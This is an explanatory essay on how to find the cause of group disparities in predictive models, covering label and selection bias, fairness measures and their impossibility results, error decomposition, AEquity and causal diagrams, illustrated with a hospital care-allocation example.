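# Fixing a biased model: how to tell whether retraining, data correction or threshold adjustment reaches the cause

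## What makes a model biased, and what counts as the cause?

A predictive model is a program that learns from past cases to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will offend again or a patient will need more care than usual. Banks, courts and hospitals use these estimates to decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial and who gets treatment. In research on algorithmic fairness, a model is biased if it treats groups of people unequally, for instance by overlooking sick patients in one group more often than in another. A gap, or disparity, is a measured difference between groups in how often the model selects people or makes errors about them.

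*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of bias mitigation methods from the past 15 years, which researchers usually sort by where they act: pre-processing changes the data, in-processing changes the training, and post-processing changes the finished model's output. A method that reduces bias in one model can fail in another, often because the biases have different causes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that seldom rates women as suitable job candidates, and collecting more data on women doesn't change this. The smile detector had been trained on too few women, whereas the hiring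 model had been trained on ratings by human assessors who marked women down, and the new data included more such ratings.

### From a question to a decision

Suppose a hospital network wants a model to pick the patients who most need extra nursing support. Its staff have to choose what the model predicts, collect records, label each record with the answer the model should learn, train the model, turn its output into a yes or no, and act on the result. Bias can enter at any of these steps.

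The hospital wants to predict need for care, but no database records this true outcome directly, so the team picks something it can count, such as spending or hospital visits. This choice is part of the problem specification, which covers what the model predicts, for whom, and what the hospital does with the prediction. The target is wrong when the stand-in tracks the true outcome less closely in one group. For example, an American algorithm predicted health costs and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar concern about four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Return visits measure hospital use, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care as well as on illness.

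Selection bias can enter next, during data collection, when some kinds of people are missing from the training data or over-represented in it. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) model this bias as a filter that lets each person into the data with a probability that depends on group and outcome. They give the example of the Dutch tax administration, whose fraud model for childcare benefits relied heavily on tips from citizens. If Dutch citizens reported foreigners more readily than each other, the data would have over-represented fraud by foreigners. The paper calls this plausible but does not show that it happened. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfectly representative sample can cause problems, because a group making up 5% of the population will also make up about 5% of the sample, which may be too few cases to learn from.

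Each record then needs a label, the value the model learns to predict. Label bias means that the recorded labels misstate the true outcome more often, or in a different direction, for one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) covers a case like that of a prejudiced hiring manager who scores old résumés. In its model, every truly positive case in group B flips to negative with a fixed probability, independently of everything else about the person. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a mechanism with no prejudiced labeller. Many medical datasets take their labels from laboratory tests and count untested patients as healthy. If $y$ is the true condition and $t$ is whether the patient had a test (1 for yes, 0 for no), the recorded label is $\tilde{y} = y \cdot t$. If doctors test one group less often at the same level of risk, some of that group's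 illness is missing from the labels. A model trained on them underestimates the group's risk, doctors who follow the model order still fewer tests, and even more of the group's illness goes unrecorded in the next dataset. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that this can also happen outside medicine, wherever a biased decision determines who gets a label.

Training has its own ways of failing, even with correct labels. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error in each group into three parts, so that the gap $\Gamma$ between groups 0 and 1 becomes

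$$\Gamma = \left| (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) \right|.$$

$N$ is noise, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. It is larger for a group about which the inputs carry less information. $B$ is bias in the statistical sense, the error that arises when the model is too simple to fit the group's pattern, and it has nothing to do with prejudice. $V$ is variance, the error that comes from which cases happened to be in the training data, and it grows when a group has few of them. Each kind of error has a different remedy. More cases reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new inputs reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without either using new information or deliberately making its own predictions worse. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example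 of a model too simple for its population. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose diabetes, differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and sexes, so a single formula for everybody may not suit anybody especially well.

The finished model gives each person a score, and the hospital selects everyone who scores above a threshold. A poorly chosen threshold can create a gap between groups by itself, for example when most of one group's sick patients score just below it and most of the other group's score just above it.

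Conditions may also have changed between the time the data were collected and the time the hospital acts. Wang and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury that performed excellently at its home hospital but did worse at five others, where patients had different risk factors. The people who read the scores also affect the outcome, and correcting the training data would not fix a disparity they introduce. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues also cite, judges read descriptions of defendants, some with a risk estimate and some without. The estimate lowered the probability of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

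### Measuring a gap

The usual fairness measures are defined using four variables: the true outcome $Y$ (1 if the patient needs care), the group $A$, the score $R$, and the decision $\hat{Y}$, which is 1 when $R$ exceeds the threshold. A group's base rate, $p = P(Y=1)$ within the group, is the share of its members who have the outcome. The true positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, and the false negative rate is one minus this. The false positive rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model selects. Each fairness measure requires some such quantity to be equal in groups $a$ and $b$.

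| Measure | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$ | Equal selection rates |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | Equal true positive rates |
| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$ for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ | Equal true positive and equal false positive rates |
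| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=b)$ for every score $s$ | A score means the same chance of the outcome in every group |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as alternatives to demographic parity. They objected that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the acceptance rates match. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between groups.

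One might hope to satisfy everything at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is impossible outside two special cases. They use a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and they compare average scores instead of error rates. The reason fits in a few lines. Under strict calibration a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of members who have the outcome and $z$ the average score of those who do not. Then $p = px + (1-p)z$, which rearranges to

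$$z = (1-x)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Balance between the groups requires $x$ and $z$ to be the same in both. If the base rates differ, one pair of values can satisfy the equation for both groups only when $x = 1$ and $z = 0$, which means perfect prediction. So a model can be calibrated and have balanced errors only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the counterpart for yes-or-no decisions while studying COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements were true. Write PPV for the share of selected people who really have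 the outcome, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With those base rates, if, for example, both groups have a PPV of 60% and a true positive rate of 70%, the formula gives false positive rates of 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Using a separate cut-off for each group could equalize the error rates, but a high-risk rating would then mean something different for each group.

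### Gaps that no faulty step produced

A performance gap between groups therefore need not mean the model was built wrongly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, found that even the best possible predictor, on representative, correctly labelled data, generally performs differently across groups when the groups themselves differ. For example, if every patient in one group has either a 5% or a 95% risk of illness, and every patient in another has a risk close to 50%, even the best possible model will err more often on the second group.

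False positive rates are especially easy to misread. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's false positive rate falls when the group gains members who neither reoffend nor go to jail, even though this helps no one who was wrongly jailed. The number of wrongly jailed people stays the same, while the total number of people who don't reoffend grows. Making predictions for a group less accurate can also lower the rate, in which case the court jails some lower-risk people in place of riskier ones.

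This argument can excuse too much, though, because it assumes that the data are correct. Auditors rarely have the true outcome, so they use the recorded label instead. Chouldechova acknowledges that the outcome of interest is a new offence, while the data include only offences that came to light. American police at the time cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, a difference in recorded base rates is partly label bias, and the formulas above do not separate that bias from a real difference in offending.

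Even a real difference may result from an injustice. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Better measurement does not answer whether the results should mirror that figure, because that is a question about values.

### Cause and symptom

The cause of a model's bias is the step whose correction removes the harm itself. In the hospital, the harm is that sick people go without support. The measured gap is a symptom, which the hospital can close without correcting the cause, for instance by selecting extra people from the neglected group at random. Testing whether a step is the cause means changing it, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the harm goes away. Statistics about the finished model cannot replace this experiment, because Hardt and colleagues show that quite different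 causal structures can produce identical joint statistics of score, group and outcome.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) applies this logic to a model that outlines structures in medical images and performs unequally across age groups. The researchers tested whether poor labels explained the gap, but their experiment on label quality left it unchanged. To test whether the gap arose because some age groups had more of the difficult images, they retrained the model on a set with 143 easy and 206 hard cases for each age group, and the gap persisted. They attribute what remains to anatomy. They reached this conclusion by elimination, because patients' anatomy can't be changed to test it directly, and that is weaker evidence than a correction that makes the gap disappear. Training on biased labels did, however, make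 the gap larger.

The reverse experiment adds a known fault to the data and measures its effect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added faults to the training data from seven standard datasets and tested the resulting models on random samples of the original data. In a census dataset where the task is to predict high income, the true positive rates of men and women initially differed by 0.08. Flipping the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women raised the difference to 0.21. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised it only to 0.09, and only removing all of them had as large an effect as flipping the labels. The experiment measures the effect of the added faults, but not of any faults already in the original data.

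Ceccon and colleagues' most useful result is that flipped labels did the most damage where other inputs, called proxies, revealed a person's group almost perfectly. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, flipping *every* positive label in the disadvantaged group did not widen the gap between groups by a statistically significant amount. The paper also reports that, in six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data than when it was included. This finding is uncertain, because in five of those six the difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

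Real systems usually have more than one fault. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) describes an employer who uses past promotions as a stand-in for skill. Promotion is a poor measure of skill, and the managers who decided promotions may have been prejudiced. Correcting only one of these faults might reduce the harm without ending it, or might have no visible effect until the other is corrected too. A fix that seems to fail may therefore have corrected one of two causes.

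### A running example

To see how the causes differ, suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group need care, a base rate of 20%. The hospital's records show all 200 cases in group A but only 80 in group B. The model's inputs include group membership. Each person's score is the share of people with identical inputs who are recorded as needing care, and the hospital selects everyone who scores above 0.5.

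In version 1, the under-recording is random, much as in *Recovering from Biased Data*. The 200 people in B who need care all look alike in the data, and 80 of them are labelled correctly. Each of the 200 therefore scores 80/200 = 0.4, and the hospital selects none of them.

In version 2, the under-recording comes from unequal access to care, which is close to what Chang and colleagues describe. Eighty of the people in B who need care have clinic records, and they score 1. The other 120 never saw a doctor, so they have no records, look exactly like B's 800 healthy people, and score 0. Their lack of care removed both the label and the input that would have revealed their need.

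| | Group A, both versions | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded as needing care | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Scores of those who need care | 1 | 0.4 | 1 for 80 people, 0 for 120 |
| People selected | 200 | 0 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| True positive rate, by true need | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| True positive rate, by recorded label | 100% | 0% | 100% |
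| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Version 1 causes harm only because the model can distinguish the groups. If it could not, and the needy people in both groups looked alike, it would give all 400 of them a score of 0.7, because 280 have recorded cases, and all would be selected. Chang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that unequal testing creates no gap in performance when the groups do not differ in their inputs or in how those inputs relate to illness. In practice, deleting the group field would seldom be enough, because proxies can reveal group membership so well. In version 2, deleting the field would change nothing, because the 120 people without records would look like healthy people from either group.

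An auditor who had only the recorded labels would find no fault in version 2, even though 120 people go without care. Its true positive rate would appear to be 100% in both groups and its false positive rate zero, and the selection rates of 20% and 8% would match the recorded base rates exactly. The cause in both versions is the failure to record need in group B, but the corrections differ. Version 1 requires changing 120 labels in existing files, whereas in version 2 the 120 people have no files and first have to reach a clinic.

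## How can the source of a gap between groups be found?

Finding the source of a gap requires a different kind of evidence from the original records, such as a second label for the same patients, a model retrained on more data, or knowledge of how the records were created. More records of the same kind would not have helped the auditor in version 2 of the running example.

### Different causes, identical statistics

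Hardt and colleagues prove the point with two invented situations. In the first, group membership is correlated with the outcome, and the outcome affects a feature such as an insurance applicant's driving record. That record is related to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score combines the driving record with the applicant's group, which looks like profiling. In the second, group membership is correlated with wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying a loan. The most accurate score then uses wealth and leaves out the group.

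To make the two match, code the group $A$ and the outcome $Y$ as 1 or −1, with half the people in each group. In the first situation, let the outcome $Y=1$ have probability $1/(1+e^{-2a})$ in group $a$, which is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. Let the driving record $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus standard normal noise. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a, X_2=x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a+x)}},$$

so the best score is $A + X_2$. In the second situation, give wealth $X_3$ the same distribution within each group that $A + X_2$ has in the first, and let the chance of repayment at wealth $r$ be $1/(1+e^{-2r})$. Group, score and outcome now have the same joint distribution in both situations. Every selection rate, error rate and calibration curve agrees, and no test that uses only these three variables can tell the profiling score from the wealth score.

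Both scores violate equalized odds, and subtracting $A$ repairs both. In the first situation, this leaves only the driving record and ends the profiling. In the second, it leaves $X_3 - A$, so the lender treats equally wealthy people differently according to their group, which Hardt and colleagues call corrective discrimination. An auditor who looks at the features cannot tell the two situations apart without knowing what the features mean, because the same numbers fit both. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) notes that statistical definitions of fairness cannot distinguish such mechanisms even with unlimited data, and *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) makes the same point in a commentary on fairness in testing.

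An auditor who cannot separate the causes often ends up assuming one. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two common assumptions about the relationship between what a decision-maker wants to know, such as a college applicant's ability, and what the decision-maker can observe, such as a test score. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that people who are close in ability are about equally close in their scores. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability, so a large difference between their scores must come from the measurement.

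In the running example, the recorded rates of need are 20% for group A and 8% for group B. If the records are accurate, group B is healthier. If the groups' true rates are equal, 120 of group B's cases are missing from the records. Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption justifies a different kind of rule. If the observations are trustworthy, a rule that treats similar-looking people similarly is fair. If the groups are truly equal, a rule that gives the groups similar decisions does not discriminate. But if the groups really do differ, this second rule favours less qualified people over members of the better-qualified group. Both assumptions are wrong when the groups really differ but the measurement exaggerates the difference.

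Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be read as a policy. The groups may differ, but for reasons outside anyone's control, such as the quality of the local school, and the college may decide to disregard the difference. Data couldn't refute this policy, but could test the factual reading. For example, a health survey of group B could show whether the 120 missing cases exist.

### Noise, bias and variance

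The split into noise, bias and variance that Chen and colleagues proposed becomes a method of diagnosis once someone estimates the three parts. For a person with given inputs, let $y^*$ be the best possible prediction, $\hat{y}_D$ the prediction of a model trained on dataset $D$, and $\tilde{y}$ the majority vote of many models trained on different datasets. Let $L$ be 1 when two predictions differ and 0 when they agree. Then

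$$N = \mathbb{E}_Y[L(y^*, Y)], \qquad B = L(y^*, \tilde{y}), \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_D[L(\tilde{y}, \hat{y}_D)].$$

These terms, averaged over the members of group $a$, add up to the group's error, $\gamma_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$. For yes-or-no predictions, the averages are weighted. For instance, variance is subtracted where the majority vote differs from the best prediction, because a model whose predictions vary there is sometimes right.

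Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The analyst redraws the training set many times with replacement, which statisticians call bootstrapping, retrains the model each time, and counts how often the predictions disagree. To find out whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues train on subsets of increasing size $n$ and fit a learning curve to each group's error:

$$\gamma_a(n) = \alpha_a n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a.$$

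The first term shrinks as the data grow. The floor, $\delta_a$, consists of noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited data. If the floors of the two groups differ, more samples of the same kind will never close the gap. Estimating the floor is hard because the first term dominates the curve at realistic sample sizes.

An analyst can separate noise from bias within the floor by comparing two models that use the same inputs. Noise depends on the inputs and not on the model, so it cancels in the comparison. If the more flexible model has a smaller gap, and variance does not explain the improvement, the simpler model was biased. An analyst can also estimate noise directly by measuring how often outcomes differ among people with nearly identical inputs.

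Chen and colleagues tested how more training data affected the gaps between women and men in a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, using a census dataset of 32,561 people. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training cases from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves imply that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 percentage points, from 6 with the full dataset, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points. More data of the same kind would therefore narrow the false negative gap somewhat but leave the false positive gap unchanged. However, the margin of error on the women's false negative rate is 6.4 points, which is as large as the false negative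 gap.

The noise estimates for the same data are even less reliable. A nearest-neighbour method estimated noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method, based on a statistical distance between the classes, gave an upper limit of 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap. All the methods gave higher noise estimates for men's incomes, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

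Where noise seems to account for most of the gap, the remedy is to measure something new. To decide what to measure, Chen and colleagues look for clusters of people with an unusually large gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The inputs may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a finer classification of managerial jobs could help. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) supports this kind of search in medical imaging, where subgroups that an algorithm discovered had significantly larger performance gaps than the usual demographic categories.

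Two further cases led to different diagnoses. When death was predicted from the hospital notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, more data narrowed some gaps between ethnic groups, but large gaps remained within particular illnesses. Error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups among cancer patients, and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. White patients made up 70.8% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate, so group size alone cannot explain the pattern. For book reviews, the squared error in predicting ratings was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and the analysis suggested that sampling more of the less represented gender could eliminate the difference.

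The proof that no choice of model can remove a difference in noise for free is short. If the gap is zero, then

$$N_1 - N_0 = (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1).$$

The best possible model has no bias or variance, so the right-hand side is zero and the equation does not hold when $N_0 \neq N_1$. Randomly altering some decisions for the better-predicted group closes the gap only by adding variance to that group.

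All of this assumes that the recorded labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues say that biased labels are outside their scope. The running example shows what goes wrong when the labels are biased. In version 1, the best prediction of the *recorded* label for the 200 needy people in group B is "no need". It is wrong for 80 of them, or 8% of the group, while the error in group A is zero. Under the decomposition, the whole gap would count as noise and the remedy would be to collect new inputs, but no input could reduce that error because the hospital recorded need at random. In version 2, the error is zero in both groups, so there is no gap to decompose.

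*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) estimates unfairness in the process that generated the data, rather than in one fitted model, and includes a margin of error. This helps avoid blaming the data for a gap that arose by chance in a small sample, but any problems with the labels still affect the estimate.

### Matching the groups before comparing them

Part of a gap may simply reflect a difference between the groups, and Pfohl and colleagues offer a way to test how much. The analyst picks a variable $V$, such as the patients' inputs, and weights everyone in the population in proportion to $P(A=a \mid V)$. The weighted population then has the same mix of $V$ as group $a$. Let $m$ be a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and $M_a$ its average in the weighted population. The test statistic is

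$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - M_a.$$

If it is near zero, the difference in $V$ accounts for the difference in performance.

If a model does not use the group as an input, different choices of $V$ test different explanations for the gap. Matching on inputs removes the gap if the groups differ only in their inputs and the same inputs carry the same risk in both. Matching on the outcome removes it if the groups differ only in their base rates and people with the outcome look alike in both. If neither removes the gap, the same inputs may carry different risks in the two groups, or the same condition may look different.

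Pfohl and colleagues applied this to two prediction tasks using American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. For income, differences in inputs explained much of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved it only slightly. Differences in inputs generally did not explain the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group. The insurance model was evidently missing something that varied by group, but the test cannot show what.

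A bad model can pass this test. If a model ignores the group and the same inputs mean the same risk for everyone, matching on inputs removes the gap however poorly the model fits, so a gap caused by underrepresentation would look harmless. The test also has little power when the inputs almost perfectly reveal group membership, because hardly any people in different groups have comparable inputs. It also assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that in version 1 of the running example, the needy people in both groups have the same inputs apart from the group field. All 200 in group A have a record of need but only 80 in group B do, so a difference remains after matching on inputs, and the auditor has a reason to investigate. In version 2, people with identical inputs always have identical labels, so the test finds no difference.

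### AEquity

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a method, AEquity, for telling label problems from sampling problems before anyone trains a full-size model. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Varied records take more examples to learn. AEquity tracks how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and from the curvature of that line it derives a single number, AEq, the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size. A higher AEq means that a group's records are harder to learn. The procedure has four steps:

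1. Draw a small sample with equal numbers from each group.
2. For each candidate label, such as "high cost" or "many chronic conditions", calculate AEq separately for each group's members with that label.
3. Compare the groups. A large difference suggests that the label picks out different kinds of people in each group, so choose the candidate with the smallest difference.
4. Calculate AEq for the groups combined. If it is no higher than the separate values, the groups share a pattern and balanced sampling should be enough. If combining the groups raises it, one group's cases are more varied, and the team should collect more data from that group.

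Gulamali and colleagues tested the label step on 1,024 patients, 3% of a health-care dataset in which earlier research had shown that costs understate Black patients' needs. Among patients at high risk by total cost, AEq differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in sample size. When they used the number of active chronic conditions instead, they detected no difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, a difference remained for every label but was smallest for chronic conditions.

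The method thus found the known answer from little data. But AEq compares how patients look in the records and does not measure their need. A label could therefore pass if it missed the same share of illness in both groups. A correct label could also fail if the illness looks different in the two groups. Gulamali and colleagues' analysis of NHANES, an American health survey, illustrates the second problem. The difference in AEq between Black and white participants was 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years, so the team switched to the five-year label. Errors in recording deaths probably do not explain the larger one-year difference, so the switch changed the outcome being predicted more than it corrected a faulty label.

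For sampling, they used chest X-rays and measured each gap as the difference between Black and white patients in AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. Collecting data as AEquity recommended reduced the gap for nine findings by between 29% and 96.5%. The largest relative reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the gap fell from 1.9% to 0.1%. The gap for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell by more percentage points, from 6.4% to 0.6%, mostly because AUC for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69. The smallest relative reduction, 29%, was for consolidation, or fluid-filled lung tissue, where the model got worse for both groups.

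Those figures are for one type of image model, ResNet-50. The benefits were small with a larger, more accurate vision transformer. AEquity recommended keeping the data's original proportions for four of the nine findings. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the AUC gap narrowed only from 0.074 to 0.070, and both groups' results got worse.

The fourth step can also be ambiguous. In the survey data, AEq was 7.00 for the combined sample, 7.00 for white participants and 6.6 for Black participants, yet the paper describes the combined value as higher than both. Its published rule would favour collecting data from the group with the higher value, here white participants, but the team prioritised Black participants. Together with the change of label, this reduced the AUC gap by up to 80%, but that result is weak evidence for the rule. Gulamali and colleagues also acknowledge that AEquity can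 show that one group's cases are more varied without showing why. If patients arrive with advanced disease because they lack access to care, the method can identify this cause only if the dataset includes information about access.

### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram states an explanation of the data by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, use such diagrams for medical images. A condition $Z$ produces visible signs $X_Z$ in the scan and leads to a recorded label $Y$. The patient's group $A$ leaves other marks, $X_A$, such as skin tone or the settings of the local scanner. In an unbiased dataset, anyone who has seen the signs of disease learns nothing more about the label from the group marks:

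$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z).$$

The equation fails if a path connects the group to the condition, to its signs or to the label. Jones and colleagues call the results prevalence, presentation and annotation disparities, respectively. For each type, they give an example of a disparity that a model should learn and one that it should not.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | A difference to keep | A difference to correct | Remedy for the unfair case |
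|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common at older ages | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group | Collect more data or rebalance them |
| Presentation | How the same condition looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | Collect better data; no general method exists |
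| Annotation | How the same condition gets its label | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels scans more accurately from English reports than from Spanish ones | Relabel by one consistent standard |

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) expresses the same division in probabilities. Prevalence disparities are differences in $P(Y)$, presentation disparities are differences in $P(X \mid Y)$, and annotation disparities are differences in $P(Y \mid Z)$, where $Z$ is the true condition. An analyst can estimate the first two from a dataset with reliable labels. The dataset does not contain $Z$, so checking for annotation disparities requires an independent diagnosis for at least some patients.

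The two examples in each row of the table have the same causal structure, and Jones and colleagues emphasise that observational data cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, they imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would remain. Older people would still have more Alzheimer's disease, but a fair health system would not give some racial groups less access to skin clinics. Answering this question takes medical knowledge and sometimes ethical judgement.

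A diagram makes an assumption visible but does not show that it is true. Jones and colleagues note that opposing causal models can always fit the same dataset. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that experts may disagree about which arrows to draw, and that some causal measures of fairness are impossible to compute from observational data. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that causal explanations of a gap depend heavily on whether the assumed model is valid.

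A mistaken diagram could also lead the hospital to the wrong fix. Version 1 of the running example is an annotation disparity, but version 2 also needs an arrow from the group to the inputs. If the hospital left that arrow out, it would try to relabel files that do not exist.

### Testing a diagnosis by experiment

Researchers have tested some of these explanations by deliberately introducing a fault and measuring its effect. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, took eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic. In each, they relabelled a random quarter of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean labels. They also measured how well a model could identify a patient's group from the image, with AUCs ranging from 0.642 for sex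 in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when this AUC was below 0.9. As it rose above 0.9, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

This agrees with what Ceccon and colleagues found about proxies, and it suggests a quick first check of whether a model can predict the group from the inputs. If it cannot, moderate label errors in that group are unlikely to explain a gap. Jones and Glocker's explanation that correct labels outweigh wrong ones when the model cannot separate the groups also fits version 1 of the running example. The check would be less reliable if the errors affected most of the data.

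Other experiments show how much the diagnosis of a gap depends on the labels used to check the model. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) introduced label errors into mammograms from one scanner manufacturer, whose images made up the majority of the data. The true positive rate for that subgroup was 0.898 when the validation set (the data held back for this check) had clean labels and 0.518 when it had biased labels.

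*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* found a smaller effect of this kind with labels that had not been deliberately corrupted. The model outlines breast tumours, and its score is the overlap between its outline and a reference, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.040 higher for the best age group than for the worst when experts drew the reference outlines. The same model appeared to have a gap of 0.056 when software drew them. Training on the software's outlines raised the real gap, measured against the experts' outlines, to 0.066.

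That study's evidence against poor labels as the original cause is weaker. The researchers replaced experts' outlines with the software's in one age group at a time, but only in cases where the software had done well, so the labels hardly got worse. The gap was 0.042 after the replacement for young patients and 0.057 after the replacement for older ones, which the paper calls stable. The second gap was larger because older patients' scores improved from 0.770 to 0.787 when their labels came from the software. Worse labels should not raise scores, so the change may reflect ordinary variation between training runs, and variation of that size could hide a moderate effect of label quality. The researchers' preferred explanation has some independent support, since young patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and more varied in size.

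An easier way to examine labels is to look at how often experts disagree. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) did this for a chest X-ray model with performance gaps by sex, age and race. Radiologists' disagreement was not concentrated in any group, and the paper concludes that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps. This check can only reveal inconsistent labels, so it would miss an error that all the radiologists share, such as a tendency to overlook the same illness in the same group.

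The table below lists the evidence for and against each cause. Several causes can be present in the same model, so finding one does not rule out the others.

| Possible cause | Telltale evidence | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from one group | The gap shrinks as the training set grows | The learning curves show the same gap at every sample size |
| A model too simple for one group | A more flexible model with the same inputs narrows the gap | Several more flexible models leave the gap as it was |
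| Inputs that reveal less about one group | The gap survives more data and flexible models, and people with nearly identical inputs have more mixed outcomes in one group | With reliable labels, outcomes are equally mixed in both groups |
| Label bias | Experts who relabel a sample find more errors, or errors in another direction, in one group | The experts find the same pattern of errors in both groups |
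| A wrong target | People with the same target value differ by group in a direct measure of the true outcome | The direct measure is the same in both groups at every target value |
| Selection bias | The mix of people or cases differs from an independent count of the population | The data match the independent count within each group |
| A condition that looks different in one group | Patients with the same confirmed condition have different inputs in each group | Their inputs have the same distribution in both groups |
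| A real difference in risk, with no faulty step | Labels pass an independent check, the model fits both groups well, and matching people on their scores removes the gap | The gap remains after matching, or the labels fail the check |

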